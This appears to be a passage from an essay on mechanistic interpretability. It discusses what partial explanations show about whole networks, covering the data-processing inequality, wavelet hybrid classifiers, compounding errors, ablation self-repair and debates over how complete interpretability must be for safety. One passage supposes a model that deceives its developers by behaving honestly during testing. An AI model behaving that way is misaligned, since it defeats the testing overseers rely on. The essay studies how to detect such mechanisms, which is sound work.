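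They are cautious about using the method to check whether a model is safe, since they think it could easily miss a dangerous mechanism. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such a mechanism, and that graphs would reveal it a quarter of the time. If the graphs reveal nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

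## What an explained part establishes about the whole network

An attribution graph can show that Claude 3.5 Haiku used its Texas features to name Austin. But graphs that reveal nothing dangerous are very weak evidence that the model has no dangerous mechanism elsewhere. Both inferences start from the parts of the network researchers can explain, but the one about dangerous mechanisms extends to everything outside those parts. Some ways of arguing from a part to the whole are much safer than others.

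### What an early layer puts out of reach

In a network without skip connections, an early layer limits the information available to later ones. The data-processing inequality expresses this limit in bits. Suppose that an early layer turns the input x into activations h, and that the rest of the network computes the output y from h alone. Then

I(x; y) ≤ I(x; h)

where I is the mutual information, or how many bits one quantity provides about the other. For example, identifying one of four equally likely photographs takes 2 bits. If the early layer gives the first two photographs the same activations, and gives the last two another shared set, h provides only 1 bit. No later layer can provide more than that, however large it is.

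A network that removes all colour in its first layer could still correctly label a banana "yellow" without breaking this rule. The banana's shape gets through, and the network can use it to guess the colour because most bananas are yellow. It would give the same label to a banana painted blue.

The inequality also doesn't measure how easily later layers can use the information. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) measured how far apart the categories of an image collection were at each layer, relative to the variation within each category. This ratio rose from 1.8 at the input to 40 after eight layers. The eighth layer can't contain more information about the category than the pixels do, but a linear classifier can extract it much more easily there. So an explanation of an early layer can rule out some later computations, but it doesn't determine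 which of the others the network performs.

A layer may also discard less than it seems to. If it applies a ReLU to both a filter and its negative, the next layer can recover the original value u:

ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u

If u is −3, for instance, the two units output 0 and 3, and their difference is −3. The first layer of InceptionV1 has pairs of edge detectors like this.

In a network with skip connections, the limit applies to everything that passes a given depth, including what bypasses a layer, so a single layer's output sets no limit by itself.

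We also can't assume that later layers receive whatever an early layer adds. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, layers tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring additions was about −0.2, so if both additions have the same length, the second removes about a fifth of the first.

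The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed too. The correction cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced a smaller set of others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes unsuitable ones. If so, a researcher who finds a feature in the output of layer 10 can't assume that it still reaches layer 12.

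### Explaining later layers without the earlier ones

If the output depends on the input only through h, then anyone who knows h learns nothing more about the output from the input:

P(y | h, x) = P(y | h)

A researcher can therefore study what the later layers do with h, by recording it or setting it to chosen values, without knowing how the network computed it. Nanda and colleagues recommended this approach for Pythia 2.8B, where they couldn't explain how the early layers look up facts about athletes.

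Explaining the early layers isn't necessary for explaining the later ones. It isn't sufficient either, because networks with the same early computation can use its result differently. For example, the "clock" and "pizza" networks both place numbers on circles but add them by different methods.

The early layers still matter, partly because we can't interpret a later neuron's weights without knowing what h responds to, though we can often find that out from photographs alone.

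The other is that the early layers determine which activations can occur. In the toy network for "if x then y else z", h₁ is 1 only when x is true, and h₂ is 1 only when x is false, so they are never both 1. Someone who studied only the output layer might not know this and wonder what the network does when both are 1. For a large network, understanding the early layers could save researchers from explaining how later layers respond to activations that no real input produces.

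In a transformer, later layers are independent of earlier ones only once the complete residual stream is known at every position in the text. Knowing only what layer 10 added is not enough, because the layers before it can still affect layer 20 by other routes.

### Replacing the first layers with wavelets

Researchers completely understand the early layers of some image networks because they designed those layers themselves. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) replaced the first layers of image classifiers with fixed filters called wavelets, then trained the remaining layers. A wavelet is a small patch of ripples at a particular angle and scale, much like the edge filters that classifiers usually learn.

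The fixed stage, called a scattering transform, works as follows:

1. It applies each wavelet at every position in the image and keeps only the size of the response.
2. It averages these sizes over a small window, so that small shifts in the image make little difference.
3. Because averaging loses fine detail, it also applies a second set of wavelets to the sizes from step 1 and averages the results.

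If x is the image, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, φ is the averaging window and ⋆ means applying a filter at every position, the two kinds of result are

|x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ and ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

Eight angles and three scales give 24 results of the first kind and 192 of the second. A plain average of the image brings the total to 217 numbers for each colour at each position.

| Test | Wavelets, then learned layers | Fully learned network |
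|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.7% (10 learned layers) | 68.9% (ResNet-18) |
| ImageNet, with a simpler design | 57.0% | 56.9% (AlexNet) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) | 93.1% | 96.0% (the best network compared) |
| CIFAR-10, with only 500 training images | 54.7% | 46.5% |

The wavelets barely reduced accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10. They helped when there were few training images, presumably because the network had less to learn.

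The match was less close for a larger network. Oyallon, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform*, left out step 3 and trained a version of ResNet-50 on the result. This version reached 74.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) says that a significant gap remained between fully trained networks and the hybrids developed after the 2017 work.

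The fixed stage of the 2018 network passed on far fewer numbers than it received:

pixels: 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528

wavelet results: 28 × 28 × 75 = 58,800

Even so, the researchers could reconstruct photographs from these results with the important fine detail in the right places. When they doubled the width of the averaging window, the fine detail came out poorly and was often out of place. This suggests that later layers would then have less information about where such details are, although a better reconstruction method might recover more.

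When Zarka and colleagues built image classifiers from fixed wavelets, accuracy depended heavily on how the network learned to combine the wavelets' outputs. Training only a linear classifier on a scattering transform labelled 27.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy rose to 57.7% when they used wavelets throughout the network and let it learn how to combine their outputs at each position. Adding a learned step that removes weak responses raised accuracy to 70.3%, slightly better than ResNet-18's 69.8%, although the network learned no spatial filters of its own.

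These hybrids also let us see how much a complete explanation of the early layers helps us understand the later ones. In the simpler ImageNet network of 2017, three learned layers come directly after the wavelets. The researchers knew the angle of every wavelet, so they could analyse how the first of these layers combined angles. It mostly responded to slow changes across angles, which suggests it makes the network less sensitive to small rotations. When they rewrote this layer's weights as waves across the angles and set 80% of them to zero, accuracy fell by only two percentage points.

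They didn't explain the next two layers in the same way, but described doing so as a promising direction for research. On another collection of photographs, a linear classifier's accuracy was 62.8% with the wavelets alone, 76.5% after the first learned layer, and 80.1% and 82.9% after the next two. The first learned layer, which they could partly explain, therefore accounted for much of the improvement. But their complete account of the wavelets helped them explain only that one layer, and only in part.

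Experiments that replaced a classifier's early layers with wavelets show that training can produce a good classifier without learned early layers. They don't show that ordinary classifiers compute wavelets in those layers, because the researchers trained the later layers to work with the wavelets. Independent evidence of a resemblance comes from the lecture slides *What are we learning*, where Tanner notes that the first layers of image networks look like wavelets and like each other.

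To test an explanation of ResNet-18's own early layers, researchers would have to replace those layers and leave the trained later ones unchanged. This is a much harder test. Yosinski and colleagues found that neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, so a fairly accurate replacement might still disrupt the network.

An explanation of a network's initial weights may no longer apply after training. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, build a texture classifier whose initial weights exactly implement a scattering transform. They point out that ordinary training could move the weights until they have no clear relation to that algorithm, even though the network would keep its layout.

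Their solution is to limit how far the weights can move. If Θ₀ is the list of initial weights and Θ is the list after training, they require

‖Θ − Θ₀‖ ≤ R

for some small distance R. They prove, under a condition on how stable the network is, that a limit on the gap between training error and error on new data grows in proportion to R. They claim only that the trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation. That seems right, because a small change in the weights can sometimes have a large effect on the output.

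### Do small losses multiply?

Suppose that a network has 24 layers and that researchers can explain 95% of what each one does. If every layer's explanation preserves 95% of what the previous explanations captured, the share left at the output is

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

The calculation assumes that the layers form a single chain, that each one loses a new 5% of what remains, and that no later layer makes up for the loss. If these assumptions held, even very good explanations of every layer would add up to a poor explanation of the network.

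Skip connections can break the chain. Suppose that each layer of a transformer directly adds 1 point to the score of the right answer, and that the explanation captures 0.95 of each point. The explanation then accounts for

(24 × 0.95) / 24 = 95%

of the total. Real transformers are somewhere in between, because their layers add to the stream directly but also use what earlier layers have added.

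The answer also depends on what "95%" means. Suppose each of the 24 explanations correctly predicts its layer's behaviour for 95% of photographs. If they all failed on the same photographs, the combined account would work for 95% of photographs. If the failures were independent, it would work for 29%. In the worst case, the explanations would fail on different photographs, and there might be no photograph for which all of them worked, since 24 × 5% is more than 100%.

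Errors in the activations can combine differently again. If each layer's explanation introduces an error with 5% of the stream's length, in an unrelated direction, the total error is about

5% × √24 ≈ 24%

If all the errors point the same way, they add up to 120%. Later layers can also amplify or reduce an error. Patrawala and colleagues found corrections that suggest a layer might remove part of an error in the previous layer's output, but they studied ordinary runs, not explanations with errors in them. When Ameisen and colleagues compared their corrected replacement model with the original model, the effects of small changes became less similar with each further layer, which is some evidence that errors usually grow.

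We can't calculate the accuracy of a whole explanation from a score for each layer. Researchers have to replace all the explained layers with their explanations at once and measure the output. Testing the explanations one at a time can give too favourable a result, because the rest of the original network may compensate for a mistake.

### When another layer takes over

The same problem affects ablation. If other components compensate for the one that researchers remove, the change in the output will understate its importance.

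McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), and measured each layer's importance in two ways. First they applied the unembedding to the layer's output to measure how much that output directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer. Then they replaced the output with activations from other prompts and measured how much that score fell.

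They expected ablation to have the larger effect, because it removes the layer's direct contribution and can also disrupt later layers. But it had the smaller effect for most prompts and layers. In the examples they describe in detail, removing the output of one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more to the answer. Many of the MLP layers had been lowering the score of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

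Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attention layer directly adds 4 points to the right answer, a later attention layer adds 1, and the MLP layers subtract 2. After the first layer is gone, the later one adds 2.5 and the MLP layers subtract only 1:

before: 4 + 1 − 2 = 3

after: 0 + 2.5 − 1 = 1.5

Removing the layer lowers the answer's score by 1.5 points, although the layer contributed 4 points in the original run. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Ablation is misleading only if someone takes the 1.5-point drop to be the layer's contribution in the original run.

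Dropout can't explain the compensation, because the researchers trained this model without it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which might teach the network to cope with damage. The researchers called their detailed examples "largely anecdotal" before extending the analysis to the full dataset. On average, the model compensated only partially.

Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) for the finding that the amount of self-repair after removing attention heads also varies between inputs. Researchers therefore can't correct for it by multiplying every ablation result by the same number.

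Damage can also make a part look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches where temporarily silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' singing, but permanently destroying the region disrupted their singing only for a while. The sudden silencing had apparently disturbed other circuits that could manage without the region once they had adjusted. Similarly, ablating part of a network may change the output because later layers receive activations they never normally receive.

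Removing several parts together can help distinguish these possibilities. In another study that Hu and colleagues describe, researchers silenced part of one side of a mouse's brain while the mouse was preparing a movement. The activity there recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. This suggests that either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. In a language model, researchers could remove an attention layer together with the one that seems to replace it. If the answer survives the removal of either layer alone but disappears when both are removed, each layer was probably compensating for the loss of the other.

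### Claims about everything else

Researchers can show that a network uses a feature in a particular case by explaining only part of the network. Swapping Haiku's Texas features for California ones gave good evidence that the model used the state to determine the capital, even though most of the network remained unexplained.

Showing what a feature does is harder than showing that it has an effect. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from its causal role. To test a claim about its role, researchers should predict which later quantities will change, in what direction, and which will stay the same, but they don't need to explain the whole network.

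"Nothing else in the network does this" is a different kind of claim, because a single counterexample anywhere makes it false. Finding more examples of the known mechanism doesn't help much. Suppose that a model has ten mechanisms that can produce a harmful answer, and that researchers have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all ten is only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

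Researchers can sometimes support a claim that a network lacks some other mechanism without explaining the whole network. They can prove a limit on the total effect of the unexplained part, as Gross and colleagues did for small networks. They can also remove the known mechanism and check that the model can no longer do the task, as Gao and colleagues did with their quotation circuit. Evidence from removal is weaker if the removal could also have damaged a backup. If the model can still do the task, something else must be able to do it, but the test doesn't show whether that other part was active before the removal.

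An explanation of an early layer can occasionally rule something out for the whole network. If the first layer of a network without skip connections converts every photograph to shades of grey, no later layer can detect colour directly, and a researcher could establish this without looking at any other layer. But learned layers probably rarely discard a property so completely, and later layers may still be able to infer a discarded property from others correlated with it. For example, a hospital can't make a breast-scan classifier ignore age just by removing the patient's date of birth, because breast tissue changes with age.

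Whether a claim of absence is true also depends on how we divide up the network. The claim "nothing else in this layer detects curves" is false of any single curve neuron in InceptionV1, but may be true of the block that Fel and colleagues found. Williams and colleagues argue that we shouldn't assume there is a single correct way to divide a network, and that the best way depends on what we want to explain, predict or change.

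It is risky to conclude that a concept is absent just because a dictionary has no feature for it. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features that occupy similar subspaces. Claims about a subspace would be safer, and claims about behaviour safer still. For example, researchers can test whether the model ever gives a particular answer after they remove certain directions, at least on a chosen set of prompts.

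### How complete does interpretability need to be for safety?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse engineer models completely. They recommended choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on tasks with clear results. On this view, a partial explanation is good enough if it helps solve such a problem better than simpler methods do.

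The same month, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding a model's mechanisms can help distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour. For example, a model trying to deceive its developers might behave just like an honest one during testing. He also thought researchers were making progress, because they could find simpler circuits that still faithfully reproduced a model's behaviour.

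In their 2025 article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large models are complex systems and that people may never be able to compress one into an explanation they can understand. They recommended starting with a model's high-level properties and representations instead of building up from neurons and circuits.

Williams and colleagues reject the charge that the field is "reductionist". They point out that a mechanism can have many levels, and that a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to treat the lowest as the most important. A biologist can explain how organs work together without describing every molecule. This is a good reply to that charge, but it doesn't answer the worry that a large model may be too hard to compress, with no high-level description that is both short and accurate enough to rule out dangerous behaviour.

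Much of the disagreement depends on which claims safety requires. An engineer who wants to know whether a particular feature can warn of a malware request can test it on many requests and compare it with other methods. The pragmatic approach seems right here, because explaining the rest of the model might add little. But if a company wants to claim that no mechanism in its model would help the model deceive people, success on many such tasks isn't enough. It would need something closer to what Gao wants, or a proven limit on what the unexplained parts can do.

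Gao's approach doesn't yet explain the most capable models completely, since his team's sparse circuits cover only particular tasks in small models. A company without a complete explanation of its model can still reduce the risk by other means, such as restricting what the model can do, so it may not need to show that the whole network contains no harmful mechanism. Whether those restrictions are enough depends partly on the model's abilities and the people who use it, so explaining its circuits can't settle the question.

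Hu and colleagues' proposal fits between these positions. They don't expect one study to explain a whole network. Researchers would first establish that a network uses some information, then work out what each component does with it, how the components depend on each other, and whether the account holds in other conditions or networks. They could revisit earlier steps if new results cast doubt on them. This would make partial explanations easier to combine, but researchers would still have no rule for deciding when they have examined enough of a network to say that something isn't there.
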